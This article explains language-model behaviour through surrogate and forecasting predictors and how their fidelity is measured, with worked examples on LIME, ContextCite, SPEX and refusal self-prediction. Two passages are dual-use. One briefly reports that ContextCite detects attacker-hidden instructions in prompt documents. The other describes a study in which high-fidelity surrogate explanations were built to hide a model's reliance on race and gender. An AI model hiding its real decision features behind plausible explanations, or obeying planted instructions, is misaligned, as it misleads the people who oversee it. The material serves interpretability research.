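# Learned predictors of language model behaviour as explanations, and how their fidelity is judged

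## Explaining a model by predicting what it will do

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It does this using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training, rather than rules that someone wrote. One way to explain such a model, called the *target model*, is to find a *predictor* of its output and check how often the predictor is right. The predictor can be a short list of rules, a second neural network, or a person who has read an explanation.

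Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but no document records exactly which requests a given model will refuse. Suppose a user notices that a chatbot answers most chemistry questions but declines a few, and proposes that it declines when a question mentions explosives. This rule is an explanation of sorts, and anyone can test it by collecting a few hundred requests, recording what the rule predicts for each, running the chatbot on all of them and counting how often the predictions match.

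*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studies false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request, using logistic regression among other tools. The regression gives each feature of a request a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability of refusal, so a person can see which features raise the predicted probability.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) used each target model as its own predictor. Each of four models predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The study used 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, for a total of 900 tests per model. The predictions matched the behaviour in 80.0% of cases for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 95.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the other two models in between.

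Only some of these scores are as good as they look. The refusal rate on requests that Gondil had graded as borderline was 0.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, got 9.0% of its predictions on those requests wrong, so it would have done better by always answering "I will comply". On requests that a target refused only some of the time, the four models' accuracy fell to between 55.6% and 78.8%.

### Why prediction became the test

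Explanations of a language model's behaviour can rarely be checked against the true causes, because those causes are usually unknown. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not solve it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

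Even when the cause named in an explanation can't be observed directly, the explanation can be tested by what it predicts. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a model misdescribes a piece of code, supposedly because the parameter names misled it. If that explanation is right, the mistake should go away when the parameters are renamed, and anyone with access to the model can check this. An input edited in this way is called a *counterfactual input*. Such tests are unusually easy with language models because, unlike historical events, they can be rerun on the same text, or with one phrase changed, as often as the budget allows.

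Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) argue in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* that trust in an AI system rests on being able to forecast how it will behave on new inputs. They describe explanation as a way to make such forecasts, an idea they take from the philosophy of science, where it has been disputed.

### The barometer and the exact copy

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) is the classic statement of the view that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. Its first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury far more, and that heat passes slowly through glass. The conditions are that the tube is glass, contains mercury, and is now in hot water. Together, these imply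 that the glass expands first, making room for the mercury to fall, and that the mercury then expands more than the glass and rises.

Anyone who had held those premises beforehand could have deduced the drop and the rise. So explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and differ only in whether the event is already known. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction. Many everyday explanations fall short of that standard. People may say a car turned over because a tyre blew out at speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

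Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, follows Hempel's own later work in splitting the symmetry thesis into the claim that every deductive explanation could have been a prediction and the claim that every non-statistical scientific prediction is an explanation. The second claim is the one that matters for predictors of language models, and the standard counterexample to it is the barometer. If it were a law that a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer drops sharply, one could deduce the storm from the law and the drop. This deduction would fit the deductive model of explanation, but the drop does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both.

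The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives other kinds of cases in which a fact can be deduced without being explained. One can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not cause the pole's height. One can also deduce that John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills, will not get pregnant, from the reliable generalisation that men who take the pills do not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

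A refusal rule can have any of these faults. If a chatbot's refusals are always short, the length of a reply predicts very well whether it is a refusal, but the reply is short because the model refused, as in the flagpole example. The rule "It refuses requests for bomb recipes in French" may never fail, even if the model would refuse them in any language, as in the pills example. The barometer's fault could arise with prompts like Gondil's, which were the most harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts. If the prompts in such a collection happened to share a turn of phrase, a rule based only on that phrase would predict the refusals, even though the target was responding to the harmful content.

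A phrase in a prompt may predict that the target model will refuse without causing the refusal. To test this, researchers can remove the phrase from a harmful request, leave the harmful content in place, and check whether the model still refuses. Prediction on edited inputs is therefore usually a harder test than prediction on unedited ones, because a predictor that relies on such a phrase can fail once it is removed.

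Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), accepts that the symmetry thesis failed, but thinks philosophers overreacted when they dropped prediction from the theory of explanation. She proposes that an explanation is a tool for reasoning to *new* predictions, which then test it, and that it need not have predicted the event it explains. Someone who believes that low pressure brings rain will expect rain at the next low, will sometimes be wrong, and will learn that temperature and moisture also matter. A just-so story about how the leopard got its spots produces no new predictions to test.

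The word "new" matters because a person who fits an account to known results can fudge it. Douglas follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in holding that successful prediction is better evidence for this reason. She counts even a claim about the past as a prediction if the person making it does not know the answer. Work on language models uses "prediction" in the same way, since the target's outputs are often already recorded when the predictor guesses them.

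Unlike the barometer, a predictor can reproduce every cause of the target's behaviour and still explain nothing. If all of the target's weights are copied onto a second computer, the copy will give the same output as the target on every input, apart from differences due to the random draws by which most language models choose their words. No predictor can be more accurate than that, but anyone who could not understand the original will not understand the copy either.

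Philosophers have discussed this problem using Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows every fact about a deterministic world and can predict all of it. According to Douglas, Salmon argued in 1978 that we would want explanations even if we had the demon's powers, because they give knowledge of mechanisms, but he later wrote that the demon "would have no occasion to ask 'Why?'" Douglas herself argues that people need explanations because their minds are finite, and explanations make a complicated world manageable enough to reason about.

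That seems right for language models too. An exact copy of a model fails as an explanation because people can't reason with it. They can only run it, and they could already run the original. So whether a predictor explains anything depends partly on who will use it, which makes its value as an explanation awkward to measure with a single number.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

*Fidelity* is how closely a predictor's outputs agree with the target model's on a stated set of inputs. *Faithfulness* is whether an explanation describes what produced the target's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation. Usage varies. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, gives "fidelity" as another name for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe fidelity as an accuracy score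 for mimicking the model's decisions. This narrower sense is more useful because it leaves open how strongly agreement indicates faithfulness.

Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires the further premise that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind existing tests, but do not try to prove it. Lyu and colleagues reject it, using sorting algorithms as a counterexample. One algorithm swaps neighbouring items until the list is in order, while another cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both return identical results for every list, but an accurate description of how one works is false of the other. Matching a model's outputs therefore can't fully confirm a predictor as a claim about that model, although a mismatch counts against it.

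An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. Lyu and colleagues give the example of asking people which words they themselves would rely on in a task, then presenting the answer as an explanation of the model. It would be thoroughly convincing but have nothing to do with the model. Their opposite extreme is the copied weights, which are perfectly faithful but not at all plausible. They also cite a real experiment from 2020. Some researchers explain a model by its attention weights, which set how much it draws on each word of the input. Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still relying on gender, so anyone who trusted the attention weights would have thought the model unbiased. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will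 reoffend.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights and distrusting the others, even though all the explanations are false by design. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility as a dimension of quality separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

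Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call for grading faithfulness on particular tasks or regions of the input space, and fidelity should be graded the same way. In Gondil's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95.7% overall, but 98.8% on requests it almost never refused and 77.8% on requests it usually, but not always, accepted.

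### Agreement rate and R²

The simplest measure of fidelity is the *agreement rate*, the share of inputs on which the predictor's answer equals the target's. If they match on 184 requests out of 200, the rate is 92%. The target's answers don't have to be correct, so if the target gives 54 for seven times eight, the predictor should also give 54.

Agreement suits outputs that fall into a few categories, such as refuse and comply. For numerical outputs, the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the target's outputs that the predictor accounts for. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the predictor's squared errors to the sum of the squared differences between the target's outputs and their average. A perfect predictor scores 1, one that always predicts the target's average scores 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative score.

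Suppose a target model, run many times on each of four requests, refuses them at rates of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The mean rate is 0.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.68. A predictor that gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 has squared errors totalling 0.04, for an R² of about 0.94. Another, whose predictions are closer to 0.5, gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Its squared errors total 0.40, for an R² of about 0.41. Yet both predictors correctly identify which requests the target is more likely than not to refuse.

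"Accounts for" is a bookkeeping term here. Barometer readings account for a good deal of the variation in the weather.

### Three forms of predictor

Predictors of language models come as readable surrogates, as opaque forecasters, and as explanations paired with a reader.

A *surrogate* is a model that people inspect in place of the target, such as a logistic regression, a decision tree or a list of rules. It makes predictions by itself, so its fidelity is straightforward to measure. Lyu and colleagues consider this the most rigorous version of the prediction test because no outside interpreter can affect the result. But it remains uncertain whether the surrogate's readable parts correspond to anything in the target. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would prefer people to build readable models from the start rather than explain opaque ones afterwards.

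A *behaviour forecaster* predicts what a model will do without giving a readable explanation. Levy and colleagues train a neural network on the recorded behaviour of a target model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. From one such record, the network estimates how likely the target is to repeat its answer on another run, or how much removing each part of the prompt would change that answer. They say openly that this bypasses the explanation step, so the user gets only the forecasts that an explanation was supposed to make possible. Gondil's self-predicting models are similar, although they had no special training for the task. Each gave a yes or no, a confidence from 1 to 5 and a rating of the request's harm, but no rule.

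Most explanations, such as a paragraph of English, don't produce predictions on their own, so someone has to read them and predict what the model will do. Jacovi and Goldberg credit this approach to a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in which people see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and say what the model will do. *Simulatability* is how well the reader predicts the model's behaviour. The reader can also be a language model, as in the tests of interpretability tools by Karvonen and colleagues.

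The resulting score depends on both the reader and the explanation, and a clever reader may do well from the input alone. Researchers therefore measure *uplift*, which is how much more accurately the same reader predicts with the explanation than without it. Label leakage, as Lyu and colleagues call it, can inflate uplift, because an explanation that contains the target's answer will help any reader predict it.

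## Readable surrogates fitted to a model's outputs

To fit a surrogate, a researcher chooses some inputs, runs the target model on them, fits a simple model to the outputs, and reads the simple model as an explanation of the target's behaviour. For the chatbot that declines some chemistry questions, a researcher could collect a thousand questions, record which ones the chatbot refuses, and fit a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions ending in a prediction. If the first question in the tree is whether the request mentions explosives, that serves as the explanation for the refusals.

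The researcher fits the surrogate to the target model's own answers, so nobody has to label data by hand. To get more data, the researcher can write new inputs and query the target again.

The tree's explanation also depends on which features the researcher gave it. A tree that splits only on single words can't represent a threatening tone, even if the target model responds strongly to it. It will instead split on words that tend to occur with that tone.

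### One surrogate for a whole task

A *global* surrogate covers every input of some kind. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published an early method, Trepan, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). It builds a decision tree that imitates a neural network. Each question in a tree splits the examples, so questions near the bottom are usually chosen using very few of them. Trepan avoids this by generating new inputs that would reach that part of the tree and running the network on them. Bastani, Kim and Bastani took a similar approach in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), estimating the distribution of the inputs and sampling new ones from the region belonging to each branch.

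Those methods suit data that come in columns, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. For text, *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) used words as features. It fitted a surrogate to a neural network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to a hospital's summary of a patient's stay. The surrogate is a set of 8,922 linear regressions, one for each code, and each adds up weights for the words in the summary.

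A surrogate like this could score well by learning some medicine, without learning anything specific to the network. So Wood-Doughty and colleagues also trained an ordinary logistic regression on the codes that hospitals had assigned. On summaries that neither model had seen, the surrogate's scores correlated with the network's at 0.79, and the ordinary regression's at −0.20. The surrogate was much worse at reproducing the network's yes-or-no decisions, with an F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added codes, of 0.42 out of 1. This may be partly because its outputs weren't scaled as probabilities.

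A list of word weights can't be expected to imitate a modern language model on everything people ask it. A smaller language model might, but it would be about as hard to read as the target. Researchers who want a readable surrogate have mostly limited what it has to imitate, often to the model's behaviour on a single input.

### LIME and the neighbourhood of one input

A *local* surrogate imitates the target on altered copies of one input. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). To explain how a classifier labelled a film review, LIME makes copies of the review with random words removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a model that adds up weights for the words that remain. From a family G of simple models, it picks the g that minimises

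$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here x is the original review, z is an altered copy, f(z) is the target's output on the copy and g(z) is the surrogate's prediction. The factor π<sub>x</sub>(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, so an error on a review with one word missing counts more than an error on one with half its words missing. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of words with nonzero weights. Without the penalty, the surrogate could usually fit a little better by giving every word a weight, but most readers would find it too long.

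The fidelity of a local surrogate is its agreement with the target in that neighbourhood. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists versions of this measure that use real neighbouring inputs and versions that use artificial ones. The choice matters because a review with random words missing is an unusual input for a classifier. Wood-Doughty and colleagues cite not needing such inputs as an advantage of their global surrogate. They also note that LIME's weights are hard to combine across inputs, since a word can get a high weight in one review and a low one in the next.

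### Removing sentences from a prompt

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models that answer questions from documents in the prompt. They wanted to find the sentences that led the model to its answer. Those sentences may not support the answer, because the model may have misread them.

ContextCite keeps or removes each sentence with equal probability and computes how likely the target is to give its original answer from the remaining sentences. After 32 such queries, it fits a linear surrogate with one weight per sentence. Each weight is an *attribution*, a score for how much removing that part of the input changes the output.

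The surrogate predicts the *log-odds* of the original answer, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the answer's probability. Log-odds can be any number, as can a sum of weights, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1.

One worked example in *ContextCite* has 98 sentences, so the surrogate has 98 weights to fit from 32 observations. Ordinary regression has no unique solution in this case. ContextCite uses the *lasso*, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually the case. In theory, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

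The ContextCite paper tested its attributions on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the original answer became. Another removed random sets of sentences and checked whether the surrogate ranked the effects correctly. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included attention weights and removing one sentence at a time. When an attacker had hidden instructions in a document to manipulate the answer, ContextCite gave them the highest score more than 95% of the time.

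ContextCite can miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier part of the answer. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," removing the birth date from the documents may barely affect the second sentence once the first is in place. The attribution for the second sentence can then be empty even though the information came from the documents. ContextCite also ranked the effects of removals less accurately when the parts were single words rather than sentences, perhaps because words depend more on each other.

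Unlike LIME, ContextCite weights all removals equally. Its surrogate therefore describes what happens across all possible removals, which typically leave out half the text. But a user looking at the answer to the full prompt probably wants to know what would happen if only one particular sentence were removed.

### Two sentences that state the same fact

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that a linear surrogate would fail when several sentences contain the same information. For example, suppose two sentences in a prompt, A and B, state the same fact, and the target has to answer yes or no. The log-odds of "yes" are 2 (a probability of about 88%) when the prompt includes either sentence or both, and −2 (about 12%) when it includes neither.

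Let a be 1 if A is in the prompt and 0 if not, and define b the same way for B. The linear surrogate with the smallest squared error over the four cases is −1 + 2a + 2b.

| Sentences in the prompt | Target's log-odds | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 3 |
| A only | 2 | 1 |
| B only | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | −2 | −1 |

The surrogate gets every yes or no right, so its agreement rate is 100%. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The target's outputs average 1, and their squared distances from that average add up to 12. R² is therefore 1 − 4/12, or 0.67.

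Yet the weights are misleading. Deleting A from the full prompt leaves the log-odds unchanged because B is still there, but deleting A when B is already gone lowers them by 4. Each sentence's weight of 2 is the average of these two effects, so a reader would wrongly expect the log-odds to fall by 2 when A is deleted from the full prompt.

SHAP, another widely used attribution method, gives the same result here. It averages a part's effect over every possible order of adding the parts to an empty prompt. A adds 4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its average effect is 2.

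LIME's weighting would help with single deletions. Suppose each missing sentence divides a case's weight by nine, so that the full prompt counts 1, each prompt with one sentence counts 1/9, and the empty one counts 1/81. Without the complexity penalty, the best linear surrogate is 1.24 + 0.4a + 0.4b. It predicts that deleting one sentence lowers the log-odds by 0.4, which is much closer to the truth. But for the prompt with neither sentence it predicts log-odds of 1.24, a fairly confident yes, where the target answers no. The equally weighted surrogate correctly predicted that deleting both sentences lowers the log-odds by 4. No pair of coefficients can get both single and double deletions right, because the effect of deleting A depends on whether B is there.

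### Adding interactions

Adding a term for the combination fixes the surrogate. The formula −2 + 4a + 4b − 4ab matches the target in all four cases. The last term is an *interaction*, and it is negative because the second sentence is redundant once the first is there.

The difficulty is the number of possible interactions. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples, and any of them might matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by assuming that only a few do. One of its examples is the phrase "never fails" in a favourable film review. A method that scores words separately gives each of these words a positive score, although neither is positive by itself.

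SPEX writes the target's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible combination of parts. In the two-sentence example, let A be +1 if sentence A is present and −1 if it is absent, and define B the same way for sentence B. The target's log-odds are then 1 + A + B − AB. Over the four cases, the three terms after the constant are uncorrelated and equally large, so each accounts for a third of the variation. A linear surrogate can include A and B but not AB, which is why its R² was two thirds.

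Looking for the large terms one by one would take far too long on a real prompt. SPEX instead chooses which parts of the prompt to remove using a code designed for correcting errors in transmitted messages. Each large term then leaves a pattern in the target's outputs, and a standard decoding algorithm uses this pattern to identify the parts of the prompt that the term involves.

Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random removals per input. They used a small sentiment classifier for the film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for the other two tasks, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage.

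| Task and length of input | R² of LIME | R² of SPEX |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Interactions clearly matter, most of all in the short HotpotQA prompts, where the target has to combine facts. The perfect score on the shortest reviews is less impressive because one could have tried every case. An 11-word review has only 2,048 possible sets of words to keep, and the settings behind these figures require 16,128 queries at that length. The longest reviews require 43,008 queries, which would take a lot of compute with a large model.

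The best evidence for SPEX comes from a case where its surrogate led to a new prediction. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. The last sentence adds that pulling it might strain you because you haven't stretched. When asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave many words in the stretching sentence negative scores, even though the sentence is another reason not to pull. This suggested that deleting the sentence would improve accuracy, and when Kang and colleagues did so, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

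They also report that SPEX's interactions on HotpotQA match the sentences human annotators marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotators marked a set of sentences but no interactions between them. The annotations also record what a person would need in order to answer, and a language model may have reached the answer another way, such as by recalling the article.

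*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold. It uses the fact that large interactions tend to contain smaller ones. If three words matter together, pairs of those words usually matter too. Gradient-boosted trees learn such patterns from little data. They are sums of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the target's outputs, converts them into a list of interactions and keeps the largest. About 200 interactions were enough to preserve the trees' fidelity on two tasks.

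The list that a person reads is a simplified version of the trees, which are a surrogate for the target model. Butler and colleagues warn that if the trees fit badly, the interactions may not represent the target model's reasoning. In simulations, the trees fit badly when large interactions had no smaller ones inside them. Two hundred interactions are also a lot to read, and both papers concede that interactions are harder for people to understand than a score for each word.

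A surrogate can cover parts of the model as well as pieces of text. Butler and colleagues also switched off random sets of attention heads, the components that move information between words, in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time. They fitted a surrogate to the model's accuracy on history questions and used it to choose which heads to keep. The resulting models answered held-out questions more accurately than models pruned with a linear surrogate.

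### Prototypes and stated reasons

Scores for single words or sentences don't show what kind of content the target responds to. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) therefore built a surrogate for a whole classification task out of *prototypes*, typical patterns that a person can recognise. Their method, ProtoSurE, compares each sentence of a text with every prototype and illustrates each prototype with the closest sentence from the training texts.

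In the paper's example, a hotel review contains the sentence "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable." The sentence has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness, whose weight towards a positive verdict is 0.95, so it contributes their product, 0.87, to the positive score. A sentence about helpful staff contributes 0.70 and one about breakfast 0.45. The total of 2.02 is higher than the negative score of 0.45, so ProtoSurE predicts that the target model will call the review positive.

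ProtoSurE's agreement with the target model averaged 89.6% across four open models and four tasks. It ranged from 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on DBPedia, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, to 98.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on hotel reviews. ProtoSurE doesn't need much data, reaching 96.5% agreement with Llama-3.1-8B using 128 hotel reviews.

The surrogate's weights and similarities are easy to follow, but the similarities come from a neural network that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and readers have to take that part on trust. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000 prototypes, and agreement tended to improve as the number grew, but 4,000 is more than anyone would read.

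Wei and colleagues also tested whether the sentences ProtoSurE ranks highly matter to the target by removing them and measuring the drop in the probability of the target's original label. The drop was 0.283 for Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia but only 0.002 for Llama-3.2-3B on film reviews, although ProtoSurE agreed with that model on 85.5% of reviews. ProtoSurE may have picked the wrong sentences, or it may have picked good ones and the target may have used the same opinion expressed elsewhere in the review, as with sentences A and B. The other attribution methods in the study did no better on those reviews.

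In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) use features supplied by the target language model. They ask the model to classify a text, give a probability, and list the factors behind its decision with a weight for each. Then they change the weights slightly, return them to the model and ask for a new probability. After repeating this many times, they fit a linear surrogate that predicts the probability from the weights.

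Across four commercial models and three tasks, LAMP's surrogates had an R² between 0.16 and 0.42. The range for LIME, using words as features, was 0.14 to 0.46. Chen and colleagues conclude that "many LLMs exhibit locally linear decision landscapes". This seems generous, because even the best LAMP surrogate leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation may be noise, since a model can give different probabilities when given the same prompt twice.

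Chen and colleagues also tested the surrogate on real changes to the text. They had a language model rewrite each text to shift the factors, for example by changing "thoroughly uninteresting" to "somewhat engaging" in a film review. The target then classified the new version and gave new weights, which the surrogate used to predict the target's probability. The surrogate's errors were smaller than those from always guessing 0.5 or the surrogate's average.

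This shows that the models' stated reasons and stated probabilities vary together, but not that the reasons produced the classification. Chen and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that. A model could label a comment hateful because of one slur, give "hostile tone" as its reason, and still easily pass the test if comments that sound more hostile also contain more slurs.

### Rudin's objection

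*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that surrogates of this kind must be wrong about some inputs, because one that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%, and a judge or doctor who can't tell which inputs those are has no good reason to trust a given explanation or the model it describes.

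Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest just as accurately.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues accept that no surrogate will be perfect, and reply that one can measure whether it is "faithful enough" for a given use. For a high-stakes decision, one can also check whether the surrogate and the target agree on that case. This check answers the worry about not knowing which tenth of the outputs is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the surrogate and the target agree for the same reasons. In the two-sentence example, both answer yes to the full prompt, yet the surrogate's weights are still misleading.

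Rudin's remedy also can't be applied to most uses of language models. Her argument that readable models can be just as accurate is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of offences. No list of rules can summarise a contract or debug a program. The remedy still makes sense when a company uses a language model for a narrow decision, such as sorting complaints. If a surrogate agrees with the language model almost every time, the company could consider using the surrogate instead.

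Her dilemma is a weaker objection to local surrogates. The formula −2 + 4a + 4b − 4ab matches the target exactly on all four versions of its prompt, yet nobody would use it in place of a language model. It can be both simple and exact because it covers only those four versions, so it can't be used to predict the target's behaviour on other prompts.

### Equally accurate surrogates that disagree

Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a surrogate can match a model almost perfectly while using completely different features. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. In the data she has worked with, race is correlated with both. A surrogate could therefore predict such a model's outputs fairly well from race and give the false explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black," even though the model never received anyone's race.

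When the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, it had fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin believes this surrogate couldn't settle whether COMPAS depends on race, because COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear. If a linear model gets the effect of age wrong, some of the error can end up in the weight for race. Rudin doesn't claim that COMPAS ignores race. She would rather people called such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

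The two-sentence example has the same problem if the surrogate has to be a rule about a single sentence. "Yes if A is present" matches the target in three cases out of four, and so does "yes if B is present". The two rules have the same fidelity and complexity but give different explanations. A method designed to use few features will show the user only one of them, and the choice may depend on which removals it happened to sample.

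A tie between two rules can be harder to notice in ordinary data. If "detonate" and "explosive" always occur together in a collection of requests, a rule about one word will score the same as a rule about the other until someone edits a request so that it contains only one of the words.

A dishonest developer could exploit the fact that a surrogate can match a model's decisions closely without showing which features the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this in *"How Do I Fool You?"* (2020) with a bail-decision model they had deliberately built to rely on race and gender. They produced surrogates that matched its decisions closely but used correlated features in place of race and gender. Law students were more willing to trust the model when the explanation they saw left out race and gender than when it included them. They could not have detected the problem from a fidelity score,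 because the misleading explanations also had high fidelity.

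## How agreement is measured and what it must be compared with

A predictor can have high fidelity without having learned anything about its target. To interpret a fidelity score, we need to know which disagreements the measure counts and how well a much cruder predictor would do on the same inputs.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose that on input i a target produces each possible output y with probability p<sub>i</sub>(y), and a predictor gives those outputs probabilities q<sub>i</sub>(y). *Top-answer agreement* is the agreement rate between their most likely outputs on n inputs:

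$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\arg\max_y p_i(y)=\arg\max_y q_i(y)\Bigr]$$

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, report it together with the average *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) from the target to the predictor:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_y p_i(y)\,\log\frac{p_i(y)}{q_i(y)}$$

This formula can be read in terms of surprise, defined as minus the logarithm of the probability a person gave to an output. The KL divergence is how much more surprised, on average, someone who trusted the predictor would be by the target's outputs than someone who knew the target's true probabilities. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

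Top-answer agreement does not account for confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model assigns two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another assigns them 0.51 and 0.49. The models count as disagreeing, although their probabilities are nearly the same. A model that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 counts as agreeing with the second model, although it is much more confident.

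KL divergence measures such differences, but it requires the target's probabilities, or enough runs to estimate them. It also has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a predictor gives zero probability to something the target sometimes does.

The divergence also depends on the direction in which it is measured. Suppose the target gives two replies equally often, and the predictor puts 98% on one and 2% on the other. The divergence is 1.27 from target to predictor and 0.60 from predictor to target. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) explains the difference for a student model trained to imitate a teacher. The first direction penalises the student for giving low probability to words the teacher favours, and the second penalises it for giving probability to words that are unlikely for the teacher. A predictor that captures only one of the target's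 common behaviours therefore receives a smaller penalty under the second.

When the output is a single number, such as a refusal rate, researchers often report a correlation. With t<sub>i</sub> for the target's number and s<sub>i</sub> for the predictor's, the *squared correlation* is

$$r^2=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)(s_i-\bar s)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2\;\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

where the bars mark averages. This is the R² the predictor would get if someone first stretched and shifted its outputs to fit the target's as well as possible. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses it to compare the log-odds of two language models.

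*Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's, uses only the order of the numbers. If d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between an input's position in the target's order and its position in the predictor's, and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Levy and colleagues report both Pearson's and Spearman's correlations for their forecasts of how often a target model would repeat its answer. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses Spearman's to check whether a small network ranks prompts correctly by uncertainty.

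The target in an earlier example refused four requests at rates of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Here are the scores of three predictors of those rates.

| Measure | A: 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | B: 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | C: 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-answer agreement | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Average KL divergence | 0.07 | 0.30 | 1.46 |
| R² | 0.94 | 0.41 | −1.28 |
| Squared correlation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
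| Rank correlation | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

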